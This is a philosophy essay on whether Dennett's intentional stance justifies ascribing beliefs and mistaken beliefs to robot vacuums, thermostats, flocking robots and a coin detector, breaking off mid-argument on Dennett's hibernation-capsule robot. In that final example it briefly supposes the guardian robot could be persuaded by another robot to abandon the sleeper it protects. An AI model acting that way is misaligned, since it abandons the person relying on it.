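# Whether the intentional stance licenses ascribing representations and misrepresentations to robots and learning systems

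## The intentional stance and what it would mean for it to license an ascription

The intentional stance is a strategy for predicting behaviour. One treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to do whatever those beliefs and desires make reasonable. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named the strategy in 1971 and defended it for decades. People routinely apply it to one another, and also to animals and machines. An engineer will say that a robot thought the door was open, or that a car mistook a flooded road for a passable one.

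Remarks of this kind ascribe representations. A representation is a state that stands for some condition of the world and guides behaviour accordingly. Its content is that condition stated as a claim, such as "the door is open". If the claim is false of the situation the state is about, the state is a misrepresentation. This vocabulary seems natural when applied to a person, but it is less clear what an engineer is entitled to mean when she applies it to a robot. She may mean only that talking this way helps her predict what the machine will do next, or she may mean that the machine was wrong about the door, and that this is a fact about it just as its weight is. Dennett matters here because he tried to ground facts about belief in little more than successful prediction.

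### Three ways to predict a vacuum cleaner

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, introduced his stances with a chess-playing computer. A robot vacuum cleaner works as well and is more familiar. A typical one keeps a map of the rooms it cleans and returns to a charging dock when its battery runs low. Sensors on its underside shine infrared light at the floor and measure how much comes back. Over a stairwell hardly any does, and the robot reverses. Many of these robots also won't drive onto a black rug, because dark pile absorbs infrared light and the sensors get back about as little as they would from a stairwell.

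Someone taking the physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of physics. If they knew the output of the infrared diode, the reflectance of the rug's pile and the voltage at which the motors change direction, they could predict the vacuum cleaner's retreat from the rug without knowing what the sensor was for. Dennett noted that breakdowns can normally be predicted only from the physical stance. Knowing a vacuum cleaner's purpose, for example, does not help predict what it will do with water in its casing.

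Prediction from the design stance takes less work than prediction from the physical stance. One assumes that the system works and will do what its makers built it to do or, with a heart or a kidney, what evolution selected it to do. An owner who has read the manual expects the robot to stop at the stairs without needing to know whether its sensor uses light or sound.

Suppose someone leaves a suitcase in the hallway, between the robot and its dock. The owner, who knows nothing about route-planning software, reasons that the robot wants to get home before the battery dies, has found the hallway blocked, and knows another way through the kitchen, so she looks for it there. She is taking the intentional stance, which adds the assumption that the system is rational, meaning that it does what its ascribed beliefs and desires make it reasonable to do. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021),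 an essay on the forum LessWrong, also applies the stance to a housekeeping robot. It models the robot in terms of its physical components under the physical stance, its processor and memory or its user interface under the design stance, and its beliefs and goals under the intentional stance.

One person can consistently take all three stances towards the same machine. Dennett's chess player takes the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing its hardware. So describing a robot's sensor as only a photodiode and a threshold does not refute the claim that the robot took the rug for a drop. The mechanical description can still weaken the case for that claim, if it predicts the robot's behaviour so well and so easily that talk of belief adds nothing.

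### The procedure, and how error gets into it

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, laid out the intentional strategy as a short procedure. For the vacuum cleaner it runs like this:

1. Decide to treat the robot as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. It has just bumped into the suitcase, so it ought to believe that there is no way through the hallway.
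3. Work out, on the same considerations, what it ought to want: clean floors, a charged battery, no tumbles down the stairs.
4. Reason from those beliefs and desires to an act, and predict that act.

Dennett's working rule for the second step is to ascribe to the system, as beliefs, all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. The vacuum cleaner therefore gets beliefs about chair legs but none about the colour of the curtains. Similarly, Dennett observed that he does not usually come to know the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers in a room, though he could easily find out. Under a parallel rule for desires, people get basic ones, such as survival, comfort and the absence of pain, and a robot gets the goals its makers built it to achieve. This is one reason many philosophers regard any meaning in a robot's states as derived, which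 is to say that the states have it only because makers or users give it to them.

An interpreter cannot tell which truths are relevant to a system without knowing what it wants, and she cannot infer what it wants from its behaviour without assuming something about its beliefs. In 1971 Dennett acknowledged this circularity and said it was no accident. For a living creature, the interpreter can base her attributions on its evident needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. For a robot, she would use the design brief and the logs.

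The working rule attributes only true beliefs, so it cannot by itself justify ascribing a false belief to a robot. Dennett held that any false belief needs "a special genealogy", an account of how it arose, and that this account will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man in a bar falsely believes that there is a snake on the barstool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one, that he is in a bar and that the stool is a yard away. The error must still have a source, such as an illusion, a lapse of memory or somebody's lie.

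An interpreter looks for such a story when a prediction fails. According to Dennett's 1971 paper, she first adjusts what she supposes the system has information about, or how much weight it gives to its various goals, and questions its rationality only later. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner expected it to drive across a black rug and clean it, but it backed away at the edge. Perhaps it doesn't want to clean rugs, but it cleaned the beige one in the bedroom. Perhaps it is behaving senselessly. Or perhaps it takes the edge of the rug for a drop, in which case backing away is exactly what it should do. The genealogy of that false belief is easy to supply, because very little infrared light came back from the rug, as happens over stairs. Most claims that a machine mistook one thing for another have this shape, and they depend on the assumption that the machine is rational, without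 which its retreat would be no evidence of what it took to be there.

Ascribing false beliefs can look too easy, since some false belief could explain almost any foolish act. Dennett recognized this problem and gave the example of a defender who insists that a woman did not believe a gun was loaded because she took the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and that this fantasy occurred to her because of something else. Dennett thought an interpreter should count a hypothesis as refuted when it needs a string of further assumptions like these to support it. An ascribed false belief that explains only the act it was invented to explain should also count as refuted.

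### What "licenses" could mean

Suppose the procedure works on some machine and leads us to conclude that the machine mistook a rug for a drop. One might think this success entitles us to at least three things.

On the *usefulness reading*, to license an ascription is only to say that it is a good tool for prediction. Dennett's 1971 paper is close to this. It defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour one can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, but Dennett wrote that the definition leaves open whether such systems really have them. One could call the ascribed items "belief-analogues" and get the same predictions. Even this reading does not license every ascription that fits. One could easily interpret a lectern as an agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The interpretation never fails, but, as Dennett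 pointed out, everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, and the beliefs and desires were tailored to fit. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, allowing intentional concepts only where they bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. The vacuum cleaner's detour through the kitchen might pass that test, since moving the suitcase, shutting a door or shifting the dock would each call for different movements towards the same goal. Its reversal at the rug is more doubtful, because it is one response to one kind of reading.

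On the *pattern reading*, a regularity in behaviour makes the ascription true. By 1981 Dennett held that to really believe something is just to be a system that the intentional strategy reliably predicts, and whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. He defended the claim by imagining Martians who can calculate the motion of every particle on Wall Street. They foresee the exact finger movements of a broker who orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they don't see that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett argued that the Martians have missed a pattern that is really there, whether or not they need it for their predictions.

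On the *inner-state reading*, the ascription is true because some state inside the system has the content in question. Dennett compared asking whether someone has a belief, on this view, to asking whether they have a certain virus. The view's best-known defender was the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain. Dennett insisted that finding a pattern in behaviour is separate from finding a matching pattern in the machinery that produces it, so a person can doubt the match without doubting the pattern in behaviour. In 1981 he expected some diluted version of Fodor's hypothesis to prove correct. But on his account, an internal feature counts as a representation only through its role in regulating the behaviour of something that the intentional strategy already predicts.

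One of Dennett's own examples makes it hard to ascribe beliefs on the basis of behaviour alone. He imagined the discovery that some "people" are organic puppets whom Martians steer by remote control, and he granted that this would upset our view of them as believers. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, replied that the puppets are as predictable as ever, so if predictability were all that mattered, the discovery should change nothing. Similarly, if a delivery robot waits at a kerb while a human operator steers it by radio, the belief about the traffic is surely the operator's. So what goes on inside a machine does seem to bear on whether the machine is the one with the belief, even if it bears on little else. This is less of an obstacle for robots than for people, because engineers can often open the machine and look.

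### Real patterns

The pattern reading needs an account of when a pattern is really there, and Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, took one from information theory. He printed frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the frame shows five black bars, and he added varying amounts of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one per dot. A less noisy frame can be sent in fewer bits, as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88…". By this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody thinks of that description.

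Suppose the phrase describing the bars takes 100 bits. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of the 900 dots, so with nine wrong dots the whole message takes 190 bits, compared with 900 for specifying every dot separately. With eighty wrong dots, the message reaches 900 bits and saves nothing. A better code can list the exceptions more compactly. When a quarter of the dots are wrong, it can specify them all in roughly 730 bits, so describing the bars still saves about 70 bits. Once half the dots are wrong at random, no code saves anything on average. By this test, a very noisy pattern can still be real, but with enough noise it stops being real.

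People often don't need a description to list every exception. "Bars, with about a quarter of the dots wrong" doesn't specify every dot, but a person could use it to bet on the next dot and make money. Dennett thought that talk of belief and desire is like this. A robot vacuum cleaner that issues ten wheel commands a second issues 36,000 in an hour. The one-line description "It covers the open floor, keeps away from drops and goes home when the battery is low" leaves out every wobble, but a person could use it to predict a good deal about where the robot will be.

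A pattern of this kind is still there when we know exactly how the underlying machinery works. Dennett illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off by a single rule about how many of their eight neighbours are on. Nothing in that world is hidden, and its physics is perfectly predictable. In principle, one can build a general-purpose computer out of on the order of ten trillion cells and have it play chess. An observer who recognised the chess player could predict what the grid would show next by considering what a good move would be, instead of working out the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps.

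The test allows two different patterns to be real in the same data, so the pattern reading can make an ascription true and still leave open whether there was a mistake. Dennett imagined two interpreters who each predict a woman called Ella well over the long run but whose schemes disagree on important occasions, and he held that there might be no deeper fact about which scheme gives her real beliefs. In a footnote he recalled an earlier example in which two observers agree exactly on what an artefact will do but interpret it as two different computing machines. Each finds that it occasionally makes errors, but they disagree about which events are the errors. Dennett said that the question of which machine it really is has no answer. The vacuum cleaner can likewise be interpreted as wrongly taking dark rugs for drops, or as avoiding whatever returns too little light, in which case it has never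 made an error. This is a form of the disjunction problem, the problem of explaining why a state that both drops and dark rugs trigger should mean "drop" and not "drop or dark rug".

*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system properly has the pattern, a short program should be able to compute the interpretation. This would rule out contrived interpretations, but it is less obvious that it would settle the choice between "drop" and "too little light", since a short program could compute either.

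### Instrumentalist or realist

Dennett has been read both as an instrumentalist, who thinks beliefs are convenient fictions for making predictions, and as a mild realist. His writings offer support for both readings. Stich collects the instrumentalist passages. In *Brainstorms* (1978) Dennett treated beliefs as "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting action, and in "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology" (1981) he classed them as logical constructs rather than entities that a theory posits. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a passage from *The Intentional Stance* (1987) in which, "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs". That line belongs to his sketch of a consensus he saw emerging among philosophers, so it is weaker evidence of his own instrumentalism than it first appears.

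On the realist side, *True Believers* calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon" and advocates a "milder sort of realism". *Real Patterns* places that mild realism between Fodor's stronger version and the view of Richard Rorty, for whom the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders. At the end of the paper, Dennett declined to call his position instrumentalism or realism because he thought it was clearer than either label. Stich complained that Dennett's position kept shifting, and he had a point. Within a few pages of a single 1981 paper, Dennett both called beliefs abstractions and put the ordinary notion of belief midway between abstractions and concrete things. When applied to robots, the usefulness reading fits Dennett's position in 1971, while the pattern reading fits his position in 1991.

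### Systems that reason badly

Stich's main objection, in a critique from the early 1980s reprinted in his collected papers, concerns the rationality assumption. When a boy at a lemonade stand hands over the wrong change, the customer thinks he isn't much good at sums yet. A customer who strictly followed the intentional stance would instead wonder whether the boy believes that quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat the customer out of two cents. Similarly, an astronaut might set his controls wrongly because he slipped in a calculation, or because he saw an asteroid through the window and forgot to allow for its gravity. These ordinary explanations make no sense in Dennett's vocabulary, taken strictly, because an ideally rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs.

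Dennett had two lines of reply, and Stich thought that he wavered between them. The tougher one is that accumulating irrationality undermines the intentional stance. The more logical lapses an interpreter has to attribute to a creature, the more cumbersome her predictions become, until she is working from the design stance. *True Believers* adds that in the bad cases, such as self-deception, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs a person has. The gentler line starts from perfect rationality and revises downwards to allow for common human failings we know from experience, but the ideal remains the framework for understanding them. Dennett was uneasy about going further and building a fixed allowance for error into the theory of belief. He compared it to a chess rule that counts a game as legal if it has no more than a set number of illegal moves.

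Stich preferred the gentler line but objected that it still rests on a theory of what a system ought to believe and want, and that we mostly do not know what this "ought" means. It is unclear, for example, whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food there. On his own account, we judge other people by comparison with ourselves rather than with an ideal. We can ascribe beliefs to people who make familiar mistakes because we make them too, and we have difficulty only when someone's reasoning is unlike anything we recognise. Stich also disputed Dennett's appeal to evolution as a guarantee of rationality, because natural selection favours useful beliefs, and these can be false. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every similar-looking food will hold many false beliefs about food, but it may do very well.

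Stich seems to be right about people. His objection is weaker for simple robots, because the intentional stance assumes so little rationality in them. In the 1971 paper, rationality meant no more than optimal design relative to a goal and a set of constraints, and a vacuum cleaner that draws hardly any inferences can make few inferential errors. Stich's alternative, which ascribes content by resemblance to ourselves, would also work badly for robots. Their lapses mostly look like nothing a person does, so most machines would be left with no content at all. His point about evolution still applies, however. A fall down the stairs does more harm than an unswept rug, so a sensible engineer sets the threshold to allow false alarms. When the robot retreats from the rug, it may therefore be doing just what a well-designed machine should do with that reading, and calling the retreat a mistake as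 well requires a further argument.

### What to ask about a machine's mistake

When someone claims that a machine mistook one thing for another, it helps to ask first what the machine supposedly represented. The vacuum cleaner's behaviour at the rug fits "there is a drop ahead", "too little light is coming back" and "keep off" equally well, so the claim is weak until its author chooses one and gives a reason for the choice.

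Whether the machine's state is an error depends on what the state means. On the black rug, a state that means "drop" is false because there is no drop, but a state that means "too little light" is true. Something other than the wish to call the act a mistake has to settle the meaning. Two obvious candidates are the designers' purpose and how the rest of the machine uses the state.

The last test is whether the ascription predicts anything that a description of the mechanism does not. Past success is not enough, because, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment on jbkjr's essay, the intentional strategy's success in every situation so far does not explain why it should succeed in a new kind of situation. jbkjr agreed, and answered that one can demand an interpretation that holds up in new situations, but that expecting it to do so requires assumptions about how the system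 works inside. The ascription to the vacuum cleaner does poorly on this test. "It takes the rug for a drop" correctly predicts that the robot will back away from every side of the rug. The description of the sensor predicts that too, and it also predicts that with white tape over its sensors the robot will cross the rug and, later, fall down the stairs.

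## A thermostat and a flock of simple robots

A household thermostat does even less than a robot vacuum cleaner, but John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", held in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it has beliefs. His thermostat turns the heating off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed only three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too hot, too cold or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He added that it has no opinion about whether the heating is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. He admitted that nobody needs any of this to understand a thermostat and that he was partly being provocative, but he thought such a simple case made it easier to see what ascribing a belief involves.

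### McCarthy's conditions

McCarthy considered ascribing mental qualities to a machine legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered it useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He thought ascription was most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure we hardly know.

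The condition for legitimacy is harder to meet than McCarthy seems to have thought. If Ann believes that the room is too cold, she may turn up the heating, but she may also shut a window, fetch a jumper or complain, and she will probably change her mind if she learns that the thermometer is broken. Only the expectation about the heating carries over to the thermostat. This would not have changed McCarthy's mind, because he refused on principle to deny a machine one mental quality for lack of another. Still, we learn much less from ascribing the belief to the thermostat than from ascribing it to Ann.

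He also set out what makes one way of ascribing beliefs better than another. Let B(*s*, *p*) mean that the machine, in state *s*, believes the sentence *p*. The sentence belongs to our language, and nothing like it needs to exist inside the machine. Any choice of B is a proposal for interpreting the whole machine. A good one ascribes beliefs that are mostly consistent, include some of their own obvious consequences and change sensibly as observations come in. Together with the ascribed goals, these beliefs should make sense of the machine's behaviour. If a second proposal ascribes everything the first does and more, but accounts for no more behaviour, the first is better, which is why a stone gets no beliefs. Where several proposals are reasonably good, the machine believes only what all of them ascribe to it.

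One could interpret the thermostat's states as being about the room or about the air around its sensor. Both interpretations ascribe three beliefs and one goal, and both account for exactly the same switching. By McCarthy's rule, the thermostat therefore believes neither that the room is too hot nor that the air at the sensor is too hot. He expected such ties to be rare in systems of practical interest. He compared interpreting a machine to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two different solutions unless the message is very short, but a thermostat with only three states is comparable to a very short message.

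McCarthy's example from his own house is more convincing. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller was trying to turn off the flow of hot water, but a valve had stuck. Talk of belief helped to separate faults of information from faults of action. For the same reason, McCarthy wanted to say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, since saying so might help with the repair. A heating engineer would have looked in the same places if she had asked whether either thermostat was reading low. But "reading low" already treats the thermostat as something that can be wrong about the temperature, if only in the derived sense in which a clock can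 be wrong about the time.

### Searle's objection

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), a paper best known for its argument that running a program is not enough for understanding, the American philosopher John Searle attacked McCarthy's claim. Searle insisted that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, so a theory that denies these facts is false. He said that he was asserting this without argument, and it would not persuade anyone who doubted it.

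Searle's second point, which is better, is that a science of the mind ought to explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers. If a piece of metal on the wall has beliefs in the same sense as our children do, the word "belief" no longer marks that difference, and the theory cannot explain it. Searle asked his readers to think hard about what it would take for the thermostat to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious.

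McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that Searle had misunderstood him and that he did not think telephones, light switches and calculators have beliefs. He wrote that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only if it is the best way to express what someone knows about the system. He had remarked in 1979 that it is hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, which are more complex than thermostats, so complexity is not what matters. He compared including the thermostat among believers to including 0 and 1 among the numbers. Nobody would need numbers if every collection were empty or had one member, but a theory of numbers should still cover those cases.

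This answers the charge that McCarthy found minds everywhere, but it makes whether a thermostat believes anything seem to depend on the observer. Talk of belief may be the best way to express what a child knows about a thermostat, but not what an engineer knows. In *True Believers*, Dennett thought it would be intolerable if something were a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He looked for a difference in the machines themselves, and explained it by imagining improvements to a thermostat.

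### Dennett's improved thermostat

Dennett began by removing specific content from the beliefs we might ascribe to a thermostat. It has no concept of heat or of boilers, even if we might say that it has beliefs about the room and the boiler. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if it were connected to a float and a valve, or the speed of a train if it were connected to a speedometer and a throttle. The mechanism itself supplies only something like "the A is too F", and what it is connected to determines what A and F stand for.

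Dennett then added parts to the device one at a time. An eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people makes it an odd choice for controlling a water tank, which has no occupants. An ear lets someone tell it that the room is cold. Some knowledge of geography lets it work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December, which would be little use for regulating the speed of a train. Dennett also let it choose the boiler's fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping, so its states now have to fit something that burns fuel and loses heat through draughts.

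Each addition gives the state that once meant only "the A is too F" more sources and more uses, so the whole system would work in fewer situations. In logical terms, fewer models satisfy its internal states. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though never in principle, and Dennett was then willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room. He denied that representation begins at any "magic moment". Even the plain thermostat has a representation, though it fits far more kinds of surroundings than a person's representations do.

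Dennett's account gives Searle part of an answer about what people have that thermostats lack, but it makes the difference one of degree, which Searle would not have accepted. In the same 1980 paper, he considered a robot with a television camera and movable limbs, and argued that its program would still only be manipulating symbols without understanding them. He was asking whether the robot has original intentionality, meaning that does not depend on makers or users. Dennett's additions do not prove that it does, but they help explain why an engineer who says that a robot made a mistake should ascribe one content to its state and not another.

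### A candle under the thermostat

In his reply to Searle, McCarthy imagined telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot". The thermostat is wrong if its state means that the room is too hot, but right if its state means that the air at the sensor is too hot. Its behaviour doesn't favour either interpretation, because it has one sensor and one switch.

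Someone who takes the design stance knows that a thermostat cuts the heating when its sensor gets warmer than the set temperature. She predicts that the candle's heat will turn the furnace off, and that the furnace will stay off while the room cools, until the candle burns out. She can also explain what has gone wrong. The makers meant the thermostat to control the temperature of the room, and the candle has stopped the sensor from tracking it. Function-based theories of error hold that a purpose of this kind can make the thermostat's state false, but we can predict what the furnace will do without settling whether those theories are right.

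McCarthy argued in 1979 that the same three beliefs fit all thermostats, however they measure and represent temperature. He is right, but a design description has the same advantage, since "it switches off when the sensor is too warm" leaves out how the sensor works. McCarthy (1979) came close to conceding this in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, where he suggested that the intentional stance might just be an example of the design stance. He also observed that the design stance still works for some malfunctions. Someone who notices that an alarm clock is running slow can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it has gears or transistors.

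Ascribing beliefs to a plain thermostat can even make predictions about it worse. A person who believed the room was too hot would reconsider on seeing ice on the inside of the windows, but a thermostat credited with the same belief will keep the heating off while the pipes freeze.

Dennett's improved thermostat, by contrast, has several sources of information that all normally depend on the temperature of the room. Only the thermometer also depends on the air at one spot on the wall. Suppose the candle is warming the thermometer while the people in the room shiver and tell the device that they are cold. If the device still concludes that the room is too hot and shuts down the boiler, there is good reason to say that it is wrong about the room. If it instead discounts the thermometer and keeps the boiler on, it does what the intentional stance predicts of a rational system with that evidence,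 and a prediction based only on the thermometer and the switch would have been wrong.

### Robots that flock without knowing it

Robots' behavior can also look much cleverer than the processes that produce it. In *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, Dennett (1995) recalled a workshop at which the roboticist Maja Mataric showed a videotape of her robots moving together through the lab. "They're flocking," she remarked, "but that's not what they think they're doing." Dennett thought the remark vividly illustrated how robots can succeed at seemingly cognitive tasks without explicitly representing what they are doing, or needing to.

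Mataric produced group behaviour of this kind by combining a few simpler behaviours in each robot, such as wandering without hitting anything, moving towards the others, moving away from them and heading home. None of these behaviours requires a state that stands for the flock, so if the flock broke up, no robot would have misrepresented it.

"They want to stay together" is a useful summary that roughly predicts where such robots will go, but the design stance gives a better prediction if a wall splits the flock in two. Animals that wanted to stay together would look for one another, whereas robots that respond only to neighbours they can sense will rejoin if they come within range again, or if both halves happen to be heading for the same place.

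Mataric's joke leaves open what the robots do think they are doing. Ascribing the belief "too close to my neighbour" to a robot that turns away is no better supported than ascribing "too hot" to the thermostat. In a doctoral thesis on swarm robotics, Melvin Gauci got swarms to gather together, and to push objects into clusters, using purely reactive controllers that in principle need no memory and do no arithmetic while running. Such a robot keeps no record of what it has sensed, so any belief we ascribed to it would last only as long as the reading that caused it. The ascription could therefore add nothing to a list of readings and responses.

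### Brooks, and the return of the map

Rodney Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, described robots with no central model of the world. He built them from layers that each connect perception directly to action, and he reported that they operated unsupervised in ordinary offices. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, describes one of them, Allen. Its first layer keeps it from hitting things, its second makes it wander and its third sends it to explore distant places. Brooks wrote that "it is only the observer of the Creature who imputes a central representation", and that the robot itself is a collection of competing behaviours. Someone watching Allen, for example, might say that it wants to reach the end of the corridor and knows that there is a chair in the way.

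If Brooks was right, no inner state makes the observer's remark about Allen true. This would be a problem if beliefs had to be states inside the system, but not if, as Dennett thought, a pattern in behaviour is enough. Allen does tend to reach distant places and avoid chairs, and an observer can use that pattern to predict where it will go.

It is also doubtful that robots like these lack representations altogether. Müller points out that the states of their logic gates depend on the sensors, and so could be said to represent the world. Brooks himself wrote that each sonar return in Allen represented a repulsive force, though elsewhere he played this down, saying that one process does no more than pass a number to another. He conceded more about a later robot, Toto, which built a graph of places as it wandered. He said that Toto had "both a map, and a sense of where it is on the map". Müller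 concludes that Brooks was really rejecting central control, and that his systems had as much or as little representation as traditional AI.

Brooks later said something similar. In a passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, he called it "invalid" to criticise his paper for advocating no representation at all, and said he had rejected only the traditional schemes. Dennett gave the roboticists similar, friendly advice. He thought they underrated how much more competent a system can become by accurately representing what it is doing.

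### When belief talk starts to pay

Suppose a robot with a map like Toto's learns that a corridor leads to the lab, and somebody then locks a door halfway along it. The robot, at the other end of the building, still sets off for the corridor. We can predict this by saying that the robot thinks the corridor is open, even though it is not currently sensing the corridor. The error is also easier to identify than the thermostat's, because the robot has no current reading of the corridor that the map could correctly represent. The robot is using the map to choose a route today, and for that purpose the map is wrong, even if we read it as a true record that the corridor was open on the last visit.

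A design description that includes the map predicts the same thing. But the description has to include what the map shows, so it already ascribes content. Ascribing a belief is then compatible with the design description, and is a short way of giving the part of it that matters. McCarthy argued that the short version is useful even when we have the complete program, because we usually can't observe the program's current state directly and simulating it might be a billion times too slow. He also thought a programmer can often diagnose a fault as a false belief first, then read only enough of the code to learn how the program stores that belief and what caused it.

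A stored state that triggers only one response would still give us little reason to talk of belief. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. That rule covers everything it does, so there is no reason to add that it wants food. Another animal has found food by running, swimming and climbing, guided by different smells and sounds, and must now dig for it. Someone who thinks of this animal as seeking food can predict that it will dig, even if she has never seen it do so. Bennett adds that she needs a reason to expect the pattern to continue, which could be either that evolution may have given the animal many ways of getting food or that the animal can learn. He thinks thermostats fall short because nothing they do calls for this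 kind of unifying explanation.

We can therefore predict more by ascribing beliefs to a system than by listing its sensors and responses when a state can outlast the reading that caused it, or draw on several kinds of evidence, and the system can use that state differently depending on its goal. Someone who knows what the state represents can then predict what the system will do in situations where she has never seen it. A machine can meet this standard in only part of its behaviour. The robot vacuum cleaner, for example, meets it on its detour but not at the rug.

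## A coin machine moved to Panama

Whether a thermostat warmed by a candle misrepresents the temperature seems to depend on what the thermostat is for, and people can change a device's purpose without altering the device. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, based an argument about human minds on such a case, the coin detector in a soft-drink machine.

Dennett had first brought up coin detectors in a discussion with Jerry Fodor, as a simple example of misrepresentation. Fodor said at once that they were irrelevant, because artefacts have only derived intentionality, which people give them, whereas human thoughts have original intentionality. Dennett came to see this as their most fundamental disagreement.

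### The same coin in two countries

American engineers built Dennett's detector to accept US quarters. When a quarter drops in, the detector enters a physical state that Dennett labels Q, and the machine releases a drink. The detector responds to properties such as a coin's weight and diameter, but it cannot detect what is stamped on the face. A slug, which is a worthless metal disc with the right properties, therefore also puts it into Q. The makers could build a detector that rejects slugs, but that would cost more than tolerating a little fraud.

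Now suppose the machine goes to Panama. US mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines cannot tell the two apart. (US money is legal tender in Panama too, so the example needs an owner who wants only balboas.)

Physics determines which objects put the detector into this state: US quarters, quarter-balboas and slugs of a certain kind, in Ohio and Panama alike. Each object produces the state as lawfully as the others, so whether the detector is right to accept one depends on the owner's purpose. In Ohio the owner wants US quarters, so the detector is right when it accepts a US quarter and wrong when it accepts a quarter-balboa. In Panama the owner wants quarter-balboas, so the reverse is true. Accepting a slug is an error in both places.

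It is less clear when the change takes effect. Nothing inside the detector marks the change, and a counter still showing ten years of American sales would not determine when it happens. Dennett and the philosopher Ruth Millikan hold that the answer depends on why the detector is there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it accepts balboas, then the first balboa it accepts is a correct detection. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance of a balboa means nothing, and it becomes a balboa detector only when somebody notices that it is useful and keeps it for that reason.

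Later in the same paper, Dennett is less willing to rely on the owner's choice. He points out that the franchise holder may be a fool, and that we can often judge what a thing is for better by looking at what it does well. This works for the panda's "thumb", a modified wrist bone that is obviously good for gripping, but it doesn't help much with the detector, which accepts US quarters exactly as well as balboas.

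### The disjunction problem

The American owner takes Q to mean "US quarter", so Q is false when a slug triggers it. Somebody else could take Q to mean "US quarter, quarter-balboa or slug of this kind", and then the detector has never made a mistake. Ruling out the second interpretation is the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement joined by "or"), which also arose with the vacuum cleaner and the dark rug. Whenever a state seems to be wrong, one can remove the error by adding whatever caused the state to the list of things it means.

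Looking at causes does not rule out the longer list. *Covariance II* discusses what Fodor called the crude causal theory, on which a symbol expresses whatever property reliably causes it. Slugs cause Q as reliably as quarters do, so on that theory Q is true of slugs. Counting which of the two causes Q more often doesn't settle the matter either. A machine outside a school might take more slugs than quarters one week, but its owner would conclude that children were cheating her, not that the machine's function had changed to detecting slugs. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the same problem for neural networks, whose internal activity can correlate with many things at once. The problem also arises for a driverless car that labels the ground ahead drivable.

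The content we assign to a signal also determines where the error lies. Suppose a frog snaps up a lead pellet. Dennett notes that if the signal from the frog's eye means "fly", the eye sent the brain false information. If the signal means only "dark patch moving on the retina", it was accurate, and the mistake came later, in whatever part of the brain treated a dark patch as food. An engineer faces the same choice when she decides whether a robot's error lies in its sensor or its planner.

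Dennett thinks that always ascribing the least demanding content can miss why a mechanism exists. Many animals, from fish to humans, have circuits that are very sensitive to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg asked what had this symmetry in nature before there were church façades, and concluded that it was other animals facing the viewer. The signal therefore means roughly "someone is looking at you", and other symmetrical things cause false alarms. A fish can tolerate false alarms if the detector is fast and picks out half-hidden predators. But Dennett admitted that no principle settles whether the signal means "predator" or "predator, mate or rival".

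### A robot that guards a sleeper

Few people mind if the meaning of a coin detector's state depends on its owner, but Dennett's next example is harder to dismiss. You want to experience life in the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. You cannot count on your descendants to look after the capsule, so you build a giant robot to carry and protect it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, and compete or form alliances with other robots on similar missions. You cannot steer it while you hibernate, so it makes its own plans, some of which may take a century. Another robot might persuade it to abandon you. Your robot can also report what it takes its internal states to mean, and Dennett thinks we should treat those reports as very good evidence.

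If artefacts have only derived intentionality, then so does this robot, however well it copes. Dennett argued that the same must then be true of us:

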